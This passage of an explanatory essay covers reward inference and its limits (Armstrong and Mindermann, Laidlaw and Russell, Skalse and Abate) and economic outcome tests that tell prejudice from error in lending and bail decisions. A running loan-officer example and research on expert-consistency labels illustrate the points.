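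This problem is worse than the degeneracy Ng and Russell found, which arises even when a person acts optimally. Researchers can reduce that degeneracy by watching an optimal person in many different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work when the planner is also unknown, as with the officer and her colleague when the bar rose to 0.75.

They describe three pairs that fit any policy and are plainly useless, which they call degenerate:

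- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner always outputs the policy. The officer wants nothing and decides out of habit.
- The reward is 1 for each decision she actually makes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks whatever scores highest at that moment. She wants exactly the decisions she made, each for its own sake.
- The reward is −1 for each decision she makes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks whatever scores lowest. She hates all her decisions and makes them anyway.

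A system that used the habit explanation would have no basis for choosing any action. If it inferred that she wanted each decision for its own sake, it would copy her decisions, including her prejudice, and reward inference would again become imitation. If it inferred that she hated her decisions, it would reverse every approval and refusal.

Perhaps a system that cannot tell which reward is right could at least act cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann answer with a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. The regret of a policy is the difference between the most that anyone could have achieved by a given reward and what the policy achieves by it:

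Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Whatever policy the system follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Suppose the system must decide one application, and the person values one answer at 1 and the other at −1, but the system doesn't know which. The largest possible regret is 2, and the system risks it by always approving. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1 either way. The theorem rules out a better guarantee than this, yet a bank that decided loans by coin toss would hardly be serving its officer's aims.

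### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When many theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Machine-learning methods often have a similar preference built in. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring simplicity doesn't help infer a decision-maker's aims from choices alone. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

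Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum. For example, a program for the reward that is 1 for whatever the officer does is the program for her policy plus a line that checks whether an action matches it. A system that prefers simple explanations will therefore rank these useless pairs among the best.

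Preferring the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's aims from their opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, so do the same planner and reward with both signs reversed, and reversing them adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The same choice can be sensible under opposite aims. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has four tens. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win this hand, to flatter him, and think from his confident play that he has the four tens.

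Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wanted. In one well-known experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. People also disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and after hearing an argument, participants in another study changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational. A sensible explanation therefore contains information that isn't in the policy, about whoever is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of their case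 is qualitative, and state it as a conjecture.

The loan file is a small case, so the sensible explanations are short, but the bank still can't use simplicity to choose between them. Prejudice and mistaken belief each add one number, 0.10, for group R. The prejudice explanation adds it to the reward, and the mistaken-belief explanation adds it to the planner.

To infer a decision-maker's aims from their choices, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are premises about what people value, or how they err, that can't be learned from observed behaviour alone. One example is that loan officers want to be repaid. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the point to David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

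### Objections

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest-scoring action, take short programs. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. I don't think a language designed to favour the sensible explanation would rescue the simplicity rule, though, because its designer must already know which explanation is sensible and would be building that normative assumption into the language.

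Other measures of simplicity do no better. A measure could penalise slow programs, which would count against the explanation on which the officer wants exactly what she does, since the planner has to work through her whole policy once for every possible action. But the explanation on which she acts from habit runs about as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to speed up the other two degenerate explanations. Some people had suggested to them that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but someone could then use one of them for some situations and another for the rest.

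Another fair objection is that the regret bound covers aims nobody has, such as a loan officer's secret wish for defaults. Excluding such aims is harmless, but it relies on knowledge about people that isn't in the file, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point. The simplicity argument doesn't depend on a worst case, because it concerns the explanations that a system following standard advice would favour. In any case, the hard part in lending is choosing between prejudice and mistaken belief as explanations, and both are common.

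The most interesting objection is that people judge what others want and where they went wrong all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. This is encouraging, because engineers might find these assumptions and build them in. But agreement is weaker evidence that a judgement is right when the observers share the decider's prejudice. The panel members at St George's, for example, would probably have agreed about why an applicant with a foreign name deserved a lower grade.

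### What choices reveal under stronger assumptions

Several researchers have shown what a system can learn if it is allowed some assumptions. The result closest to lending is by Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They study a person who must say yes or no based on limited information, where one answer will turn out to be correct. She suffers a loss of c for a wrong yes and 1 − c for a wrong no. They show that she does best by saying yes whenever the probability that yes is correct is at least c. Her cut-off therefore shows how she weighs the two kinds of mistake. A cut-off of 0.60 means that she assigns a loss of 0.60 to a bad loan and 0.40 to a missed good one, which is the ratio of one and a half that suited the bank.

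To find c, an analyst works out the probability for each past case and looks for the point where the decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed is at most

log(2/δ) / (d × ε)

where ε is the error the analyst will accept, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and d is how densely the cases lie around the cut-off. If the officer's estimates are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90, d is 1/0.40 = 2.5. In that case 148 decisions are enough to place her bar within 0.01 with 95% probability.

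Decisions made under uncertainty reveal more about people's values than decisions where the facts are clear. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. But people with different values will disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is certain, no method can infer how a decision-maker makes such trade-offs, however many decisions it observes. This may be surprising, since one might expect uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer.

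The method also works for some people who make systematic errors. An emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat someone for a heart attack. As long as she uses those two readings as well as anyone could, the analyst can still recover her c. If the analyst doesn't know which readings she uses, the method needs a further technical condition and many more observed decisions.

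Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for each group of people. They write that if the values differ, one might conclude that the decision-maker is discriminating. In the loan file, the estimates would be 0.60 for most applicants and 0.70 for group R, so the analyst would report prejudice.

But Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision-maker and the analyst both know the true probabilities. The mistaken colleague doesn't know them, so the analyst would wrongly report her as prejudiced. The allowance for systematic errors doesn't cover her either, because it assumes that a person who misreads the evidence still chooses the best cut-off given that misreading. The analyst would make the same mistake about the officer under instruction. Laidlaw and Russell also say that an analyst rarely knows the true probabilities. A bank would have to estimate them from repayment records,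 which don't exist for the people its officers refused.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn decision-makers' errors as well as their aims. In their example, a graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes she plans well might conclude that she didn't care about the deadline, when she had underestimated the work. Nobody has a complete list of such errors, so Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn from behaviour how the decision-maker plans.

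To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, one group of researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough on its own, because the system could still conclude that she always does the opposite of what she wants. They therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that her planning is close to optimal or that the system already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

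The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were overconfident, some were short-sighted and some gave in to small rewards nearby. After inferring the rewards, the system used them to plan its own route, and the researchers measured what share of the greatest possible true reward it collected.

| What the system assumed | Average share of the greatest possible reward |
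|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Errors learned, aims known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Errors learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Errors learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The system with no starting point learned almost nothing about what the simulated person wanted, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the person made no errors, it correctly predicted 72.4% of their moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the system that started from an optimal planner. An engineer who judged the two by predictive accuracy, the usual test, would have chosen the system with no starting point.

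Shah and colleagues, who tested their methods only on simulated people, acknowledge that their results are mixed. The neural network only approximated a planner, and this reduced its performance. For the simulated person who made no errors, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the two learning methods reached about 87%.

Assuming that people choose almost optimally would rule out the possibility of an officer who hates her own decisions. It would not help the bank tell prejudice from mistaken belief, and it might lead the system to the wrong answer. The colleague has a decent aim but reasons badly, while the prejudice explanation has her reasoning perfectly towards an unpleasant aim. A system that favours explanations in which people reason well will therefore tend to attribute her decisions to bad values. Knowing what she wants in some tasks would be more useful, but that takes evidence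 beyond her choices.

Fairness can be one of the aims a system tries to infer. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a university admissions board with a reputation for fair decisions, whose principles others want to apply elsewhere. They write the board's reward as a weighted sum of measures such as accuracy, equal approval rates between groups, and equal approval rates among qualified people in each group. Their algorithm searches for weights that lead to decisions similar to the board's.

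The algorithm worked well in the researchers' tests. When the expert aimed for equal approval rates, the algorithm gave that measure a prominent weight. Weights learned from decisions about people in Massachusetts, in an income-prediction task, also carried over to Mississippi, where average incomes are much lower. There they generally reproduced the experts' fairness better than a model that had copied the Massachusetts decisions. However, the "experts" were four fairness algorithms with known objectives. This let the researchers check the answers, but it also meant that none of the experts had a prejudice or a false belief.

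Blandin and Kash accounted for the errors an expert makes, even when she aims for accuracy, because she can't see the outcome in advance. A system given the outcome would treat those errors as deliberate choices, so they required its decisions not to depend on the outcome. This accounts for the expert's missing information but not for her false beliefs. They acknowledge that their method may learn a biased expert's bias, and that different rewards can explain the same decisions equally well. Since their measures include each group's approval rate, a low weight on approving group R could appear in the results as one of the loan officer's fairness preferences.

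Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer how fair an agent is without knowing its preferences beforehand. They include a term in the reward for how much each agent values the others' welfare, which is again an assumption about what the agent's aims can contain.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Each of these methods relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's aims lead to her choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that no such model will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and artificial intelligence. The usual models assume that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise, and researchers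 can tell real human data from data generated by these models. Since every model will be somewhat wrong, it matters a great deal whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred aims.

Skalse and Abate address this question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Suppose the person's behaviour really comes from her reward R* by a process g, while the system assumes a process f. The system observes g(R*) and settles on a reward R′ for which

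f(R′) = g(R*)

They call f robust to g, up to an error ε, if R′ is always within ε of R*. They also require, among other technical conditions, that f can produce every behaviour that g can.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) could only class an inferred reward as equivalent to the true one or not, so it did not distinguish small errors from large ones. Later work measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. The measure cannot simply compare the rewards' numbers, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers without changing any choice, while two rewards with tiny, nearly equal numbers can rank the options in opposite orders.

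If the system's model is exactly right, either of the two standard models of a person whose choices are noisy will let it infer the correct ranking. But Skalse and Abate conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward.

A small error in a decision-maker's estimates can cause a large error in the values inferred from her choices. A lender who approves loans only when she thinks the chance of repayment is at least 0.90 treats a default as nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good, because 0.90/0.10 = 9. If she underestimates a group's chances of repayment by 0.05, she will approve its members only when their true chance is at least 0.95. A system that assumes her estimates are accurate will infer a ratio of 19 for that group, more than double the true figure. With a cut-off of 0.60, the same mistake would raise the ratio only from 1.5 to about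 1.9. A given mistake therefore distorts the inference most when the decision-maker demands near-certainty.

Large errors are possible but not necessarily usual. Skalse and Abate cite experiments from *Human irrationality* (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A better model of the officer is therefore useful even if it is imperfect. *Human irrationality* also gives an example in which a person's irrationality helps. A rational person near a dangerous hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards she values more, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the one she prefers. This helps only if the system already models her as over-optimistic.

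A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, the officer under instruction could not approve a member of group R at 0.65, and a system that assumes she could will mistake her obedience for dislike of the group. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of error and found that it can be catastrophic.

None of this shows up in the file, because f(R′) = g(R*) means that the wrong reward, combined with the wrong model, reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. If the bank collected another hundred thousand of the mistaken colleague's decisions, a system that assumed her estimates were accurate would predict them all correctly, while its estimate of a prejudice she doesn't have became more and more precise.

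## Evidence that can tell prejudice, error and private interest apart

A bank that wants to know why its officer holds group R to a bar of 0.70 can look beyond her decisions to its records of how her loans turned out, which officers handled which applications, and when it changed its rules or officers' pay. Economists have used such records to study why people decide as they do. Much of this work concerns American bail judges.

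Prejudice, a mistaken belief, an order from head office or private interest could each have produced the 0.70 bar. For example, an officer might think 0.70 is the right bar for everyone, but lower it by 0.10 for applicants outside group R because she earns a commission on their loans. She too would lend to group R from 0.70 and to everyone else from 0.60. The innocent explanation is that the officer knows something the file leaves out. She may require 0.60 of everybody, while an analyst who sees only the file overrates group R's applicants and so thinks she is stricter with them than she is.

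### Borderline borrowers

Approval rates alone are weak evidence of prejudice. If the officer approves 75% of other applicants and 50% of group R, she may be prejudiced, or group R's applicants may have weaker prospects that the analyst can't see. Gary Becker proposed in 1957, and again in 1993, that researchers look at how the approved cases turned out. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, quote his remark that a biased decider "must act as if he were willing to pay something" for the bias. A prejudiced officer gives up the profit on good loans that she refuses to make. If a bank's loans to Black borrowers earn more than its loans to white borrowers, the bank may be turning away Black applicants whom an unbiased lender would accept.

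The comparison has to be between borderline cases, the people the loan officer only just approved. Her weakest borrowers in group R repay 70% of the time and her weakest borrowers outside it 60%. The ten-point difference is the extra she demands of group R. This already rules out the innocent explanation, because an officer who required a 60% chance of repayment from everyone would have borderline borrowers who repay 60% of the time in both groups.

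Average repayment rates can mislead badly. Suppose an unprejudiced loan officer approves anyone with at least a 0.60 chance of repaying. In group R, half the applicants have a 0.65 chance and half have a 0.75 chance. Among other applicants, half have a 0.65 chance and half have a 0.95 chance. She approves them all, and the two groups repay at average rates of 0.70 and 0.80. An analyst comparing these averages would conclude that she favours group R. If she became prejudiced and raised group R's bar to 0.70, its average would rise to 0.75, and she would still appear to favour the group she was now mistreating. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem, because the averages depend mostly on infra-marginal borrowers, those well above the bar.

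Average outcomes can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives a lending example in which they wrongly suggest that a bank approves only exceptionally qualified minority applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) reports that infra-marginality can distort results in practice, and proposes a "threshold test" to reduce the distortion.

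Borderline cases are hard to find because judges don't record which decisions were close. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) addresses this by comparing strict and lenient judges in Miami and Philadelphia, where courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and six are rearrested before trial, while a lenient judge releases 70 of a similar 100 and eight are rearrested. The lenient judge's ten extra releases led to two extra rearrests, so we can estimate a rearrest rate of about 20% among borderline defendants without identifying the ten individually.

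They applied this separately to white and Black defendants in about 256,000 cases. The rearrest rate was 23.6% among borderline white defendants and 1.4% among borderline Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. A second method, which gives every judge equal weight, produced a gap of 23.1 points. Judges therefore took much larger risks with white defendants. Average rearrest rates would have hidden this, because the rate among defendants out on bail was 1.9 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

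The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Both results are statistically significant at the 5% level, but only just (p = 0.027 and 0.048). The method also assumes that a stricter judge would jail everyone a more lenient judge would, at least among defendants of the same race.

Where courts don't assign cases at random, an analyst can estimate which defendants were borderline. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022), on pretrial detention in Chile, describes a method that Grau and Vergara developed for this. The analyst trains a model to predict the judges' decisions, ranks the released defendants by their predicted probability of release, and treats those with the lowest probabilities as borderline. Imitating past decisions is useful here, but the method needs further assumptions about anything the judge saw that isn't in the file.

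### Animus or error?

A finding that judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard doesn't explain why they do it. Arnold and colleagues prove that a judge who dislikes Black defendants and a judge who overestimates their risk can have the same outcomes among borderline defendants. Likewise, the prejudiced loan officer and her mistaken colleague both have borderline borrowers in group R who repay 70% of the time.

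Arnold and colleagues tentatively attribute the bias to error rather than animus. Black and white judges showed similar bias against Black defendants, which would be unexpected if white judges' animus were the cause. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that judges of both races might share the animus, and their estimates for each group of judges are imprecise.

Their second clue comes from a theory of stereotypes by Bordalo and colleagues, in which people exaggerate whatever distinguishes one group from another. If πB and πW are the true shares of Black and white defendants in some risk category, the share of Black defendants that a judge imagines there is proportional to

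πB × (πB/πW)^θ

where θ measures the strength of the stereotype. With θ at zero, beliefs are accurate. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants are high-risk. With θ at 1.9, the judge would believe that about 41% of Black defendants are high-risk. Arnold and colleagues chose 1.9 because it reproduces the actual release rate for Black defendants, 68.8%, where the standard applied to white defendants would have given 70.8%. They found no bias against Hispanic defendants, whose risks were distributed much like those of other white defendants, as the theory predicts. But a value of θ picked to fit the release rate can't also be evidence for the theory, so the result for Hispanic defendants carries more weight.

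The third clue is experience. Miami's less experienced bail judges, who averaged 2.5 years in the role, showed a gap of about 49 points. More experienced judges, who averaged 9.5 years, showed no statistically significant gap. Arnold and colleagues reason that judges learn to predict better as they see defendants come back, whereas nothing about the job should reduce dislike. That is plausible, but it assumes that prejudice doesn't fade with experience, and the most prejudiced judges may also be the ones who leave. The difference between the two groups could also easily be chance (p = 0.193 with one method and 0.095 with the other).

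Another result in the same study is perhaps a stronger sign of error. If a judge ranks Black defendants correctly by risk and releases everyone below a cut-off, the borderline defendants will be the riskiest of those released. Yet borderline Black defendants were less risky than the average Black defendant whom judges released. Dislike of a whole group changes the cut-off but not the ranking, so judges must have been ranking people badly or weighing something besides risk. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* makes the related theoretical point that a range of borderline outcomes can rule out the textbook form of prejudice.

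### What a borderline case proves

Canay and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even an analyst who knew the borderline outcomes perfectly could often conclude nothing about bias.

Suppose a loan officer is indifferent to whether applicants belong to group R but favours parents. She approves parents whose chance of repaying is at least 55%, and requires 65% from everyone else. Parents are equally common inside and outside group R. In group R, the childless applicants are all well above her threshold, so the borderline cases are all parents. Outside it, the parents are all well above her threshold, so the borderline cases are all childless. Borderline borrowers therefore repay 55% of the time in group R and 65% of the time outside it. An analyst using Becker's test would report that she favours group R, though she applies the same two thresholds to both groups.

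Canay and colleagues write a judge's bar as a sum of three parts:

τ = c + λ + β

Here c is the harm the judge thinks detention would cause, such as a lost job or a family in trouble. β is prejudice. λ covers the judge's errors and the analyst's, such as when the analyst counts every kind of misconduct equally but the judge worries far more about a murdered witness than a missed court date. If any of these parts varies with things about the defendant other than race, the test can find bias in a fair judge, miss it in a biased one or get its direction wrong. This provably holds even when risk and the bar both change smoothly and steadily with the defendant's other characteristics.

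The test works if each judge applies a single bar to all defendants of the same race. The difference in borderline outcomes between races then exactly equals the difference in bars. But Canay and colleagues add that an analyst can't tell from the test how much of that difference is due to c, λ or β.

They single out the Miami and Philadelphia study as an example of the faulty logic, because its model of judges lets the bar vary with everything the judge knows. A correction to the study later changed its definition of bias. The study's researchers had already argued for a broad definition, under which a judge who is harsher on drug charges than the risk warrants is biased against Black defendants if they face such charges more often than white defendants. They also reweighted the Black defendants to match the white ones on recorded characteristics and got nearly the same gap.

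The objection is logically correct, but how much it matters in Miami is less clear. Other considerations would have to differ a great deal between borderline Black and white defendants to create a 22-point gap on their own, and Canay and colleagues' theorem shows only that this is possible.

### Comparing deciders who see similar cases

Becker's test also misses a kind of discrimination that involves neither dislike nor error. An officer with accurate beliefs who applies the same bar of 0.60 to everyone may learn very little from some applicants' papers and rely on their group's average instead. If group R's average is lower, she will refuse many of its good applicants. Economists call this statistical discrimination. She passes the test because her borderline borrowers repay 60% of the time in both groups.

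To catch it, an analyst has to know how likely each group's applicants are to repay, including those the loan officer refused. Randomly assigning applicants to officers helps here too. Suppose three officers approve 70%, 80% and 90% of group R's applicants, and 10%, 12% and 14% of their borrowers default. Extending the line to an officer who approved everybody suggests a default rate of 16%. If the same exercise outside group R also gives 16%, the groups are equally likely to repay on average, so differences in average repayment can't justify a lower approval rate for group R. The extension is a guess about people whom nobody approved, and it is most reliable when some officer approves nearly everyone.

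Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used random assignment to estimate average risk by race in New York City. They attributed two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, whatever its cause. They then fitted a more detailed model of the judges and found both racial bias and statistical discrimination. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that a judge who passes Becker's test may still be breaking American anti-discrimination law.

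Random assignment also lets a bank compare officers with one another. If head office's order or a commission that everyone earns explains the 0.70 bar, colleagues working under the same conditions should show it too. A gap that only one officer has must come from something about her. Some judges also differ from their colleagues in this way. In Miami and Philadelphia, the rankings of judges by leniency were similar for white and Black defendants, except for about 18% of the judges, who heard 8% of the cases.

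Outcomes can also reveal mistakes that dislike of a group wouldn't explain. Suppose that in group R the officer approves tenants, who repay 65% of the time, and refuses homeowners. Her colleagues, who see similar applicants, lend to the homeowners, and 80% repay. Even if she dislikes group R, she should lend to its homeowners first if she wants her loans repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in bail decisions, according to Canay and colleagues' summary. Judges overestimated the risk of defendants who faced a serious charge but had little criminal history, and underestimated the risk of those with a minor charge and a worse record.

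This is good evidence of error if the judge's only aim is to prevent misconduct. But a judge who thinks that people charged with serious crimes deserve jail would produce the same pattern, even though the law doesn't allow bail judges to punish. The method also can't detect the mistaken colleague's error, because she underrates every member of group R by the same 0.10 and so ranks them in the right order.

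### When the pay or the facts change

Private interest is the easiest motive to detect if it changes while everything else stays the same. When the bank abolishes its commission, the officer who lowered her threshold to earn it goes back to 0.70 for everyone, and the gap between the groups closes. The gaps of the prejudiced officer, the mistaken officer and the officer under orders do not change.

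Other conditions usually change around the time a commission ends, so the analyst needs a comparison group. If the approval rate for loans that used to carry a commission falls from 80% to 70%, and the rate for loans that never carried one falls from 65% to 62% over the same months, the economy or a new manager probably accounts for three percentage points of the first fall and the end of the commission for seven. This assumes that both kinds of loan would have followed the same trend if pay had not changed.

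Elections offer a similar test for judges. A researcher can compare a judge's sentences for similar offences early and late in a term, and use judges who aren't standing again to control for anything else that changes over the same period. The test doesn't need data on outcomes, which is a great advantage in sentencing. But it shows only that the election mattered, not whether the early or late sentences were closer to what the judge thought just. It also misses any interest that stays constant through the term. One possible example is the satisfaction of being known as tough or lenient, which Arnold and colleagues include in their model of a bail judge.

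Pay can also change how carefully people examine the evidence. A loan officer who starts to earn a bonus for each repaid loan may read the files more closely, improving her estimates as well as her motives. If repayment then rose, we would know that the bonus worked but not whether she had been greedy or merely careless before.

The same reasoning suggests how to catch a mistaken belief. Accurate repayment figures for group R would sway the mistaken colleague but not the prejudiced officer, so the bank could circulate them and see whose decisions change. This is the most reliable way to separate the two, but it can fail. A colleague who distrusted the figures would carry on as before, and a prejudiced officer who realised that the bank was watching might behave better for a while. An engineer with only an old file can't run this experiment, but could look for the same change in decisions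 if the bank had once circulated such figures and recorded when.

### Overruling the score

Many lenders give their officers a score for each applicant and let them overrule it. These overrides are valuable evidence because they show where an officer's judgement departs from the recorded facts.

The simplest test is to see how the overrides turned out. Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 0.55, which is below the bank's bar, and an officer approves 40 of them anyway. If 30 of the 40 repay, she evidently saw something that the score missed. If 22 repay, or 55%, she chose no better than a lottery would have, and if only 16 repay, she chose worse. In the last two cases, an analyst can stop attributing her exceptions to superior knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about bail judges, finding that they respond to noise as if it were signal.

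Refusals are harder to assess because a refused applicant has no loan to repay or default on. A bank that assigns applicants to loan officers at random can compare the officers' whole portfolios. If officers who often overrule the score approve the same share of applicants as officers who rarely do, but have more defaults, their judgement is costing the bank money. Earnest's records of its underwriters' exceptions were too haphazard for this comparison, and the Malaysian courts have no outcome that could show whether a judge was right to depart from the sentencing tool.

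A loan officer who makes bad overrides may be prejudiced, mistaken or chasing a commission. Loan outcomes alone can't narrow this down, but the pattern of her overrides can, for instance if she overrules the score upwards only on loans that earn her a commission.

### Experts with a stake

The person who knows most about a decision sometimes also has the most to gain from it. A scientist who reviews grant proposals in her own field can judge their quality better than an outsider, but she may also want her field to get the money. If she gives one of these proposals a high score, either her expertise or her wish to see the field funded could explain it.

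A later measure of quality makes it possible to tell insiders' knowledge from their favouritism. Say that outsiders give a field's good proposals an average of 60 out of 100 and its weak ones 50, while insiders give them 75 and 55. Insiders separate good from weak by 20 points instead of 10, which is a sign of knowledge. Averaged across the two groups, they also score the same proposals 10 points higher, which looks like favouritism. A funding body that excluded the insiders would lose their knowledge along with their bias. It could instead keep their scores and subtract 10 points. A model trained on their raw scores would learn both the knowledge and the favouritism.

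The weak point is the measure of quality. Later citations may be a poor measure, because insiders may cite one another and funding may itself produce citations. The insiders may also be right about their field's average and the outsiders too pessimistic, in which case subtracting ten points would penalize good science. The same problem arises with a loan officer who lends generously in her home town, though the bank can at least check her decisions against repayments.

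### When every expert agrees

An engineer may only need to know when a decision is worth learning from, not why someone made it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes training on the decision label where experts consistently make the same decision, and on the outcome label elsewhere.

Their main case is a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports deserve an investigation. The county's model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. The county chose this outcome because removal is so serious and leaves less room for individual whim. But workers know that a family may need help without needing separation, and a model trained only on removals leaves that knowledge out.

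Measuring agreement is tricky because only one worker handles each call. The method starts with an ordinary imitation model that predicts the worker's decision. Where it is at least 95% sure, and its probabilities are accurate, workers with similar calls nearly always decided the same way. The model may still be sure only because one person took nearly all the calls of that kind, perhaps on the night shift. So De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how the prediction for a case *x* would shift if the training gave slightly more weight to the decisions of a single worker *h*:

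influence of h on x = −(1/n) ∇P(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ

Here n is the number of cases that *h* decided, and the sum is the total pull of those decisions on the model's parameters. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the model's error, turns this pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇P(x) turns that into a change in the prediction. Dividing by n stops workers from counting for more just because they decided more cases.

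They then check that the influence is spread out by ranking the workers by influence and averaging the ranks, weighted by influence. For four workers whose influences are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1)/10 = 2. If one worker had nearly all the influence, the average would be close to 1 and the case would fail. Most of the influence must also push the prediction the same way. A case passes without these checks if every worker's influence is negligible.

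For the cases that pass, the label becomes the workers' decision. The method can help where outcomes don't exist, as with calls that every worker dismisses, which are never investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the mixed label improves on the outcome label if the experts' decision is closer to the truth than the recorded outcome in cases where they agree. They acknowledge that this condition cannot be established from the data.

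They first tested the method on emergency-room records, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients to prioritise. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the simulated experts were accurate about some patients and guessed about the rest, the model trained on the mixed label scored 0.858, against 0.796 for the outcome label and 0.544 for the decision label. They then tested the method with simulated experts who were prejudiced against women.

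| What the simulated experts did | Outcome label | Decision label | Mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them turned down all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turned down 80% of the women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One of them saw 95% of the women and turned them all down | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All of them turned down all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

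In the first three cases the mixed label does a little better than the outcome label, or about as well, because the prejudice never looks like consensus. In the last case it does, and the method learns the prejudice as if it were expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after mixing the labels. In the last case the selection rate for women fell by 59 points relative to men's, which is a warning sign. But it also fell by 10 to 21 points in the cases where the method worked, so the check can't settle whether the method has learned prejudice.

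They call these simulations more extreme than real life is likely to be. The loan officer example suggests that a much milder prejudice could do the same damage if the records are detailed enough. Suppose every officer at the bank requires a 0.70 chance of repayment from members of group R and 0.60 from everyone else. If the records contain little detail, applicants with the same recorded features have different chances of repaying, so the officers approve some and refuse others, and the method ignores these decisions. If the records fully capture each applicant's chance of repaying, every officer refuses every member of group R between 0.60 and 0.70 and approves everyone else in that range. Because the officers now agree perfectly, the method takes the refusals as its label, and the ten-point prejudice becomes a rule with no exceptions.

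For the hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model. They held back two facts to check the results: whether the visiting social worker found the report substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. The model trained on removals missed many of these cases. The model trained on workers' decisions found far more of them but was much worse at predicting removals. The model trained on the mixed label found considerably more of them than the county's kind of model did, and predicted removals about as well.

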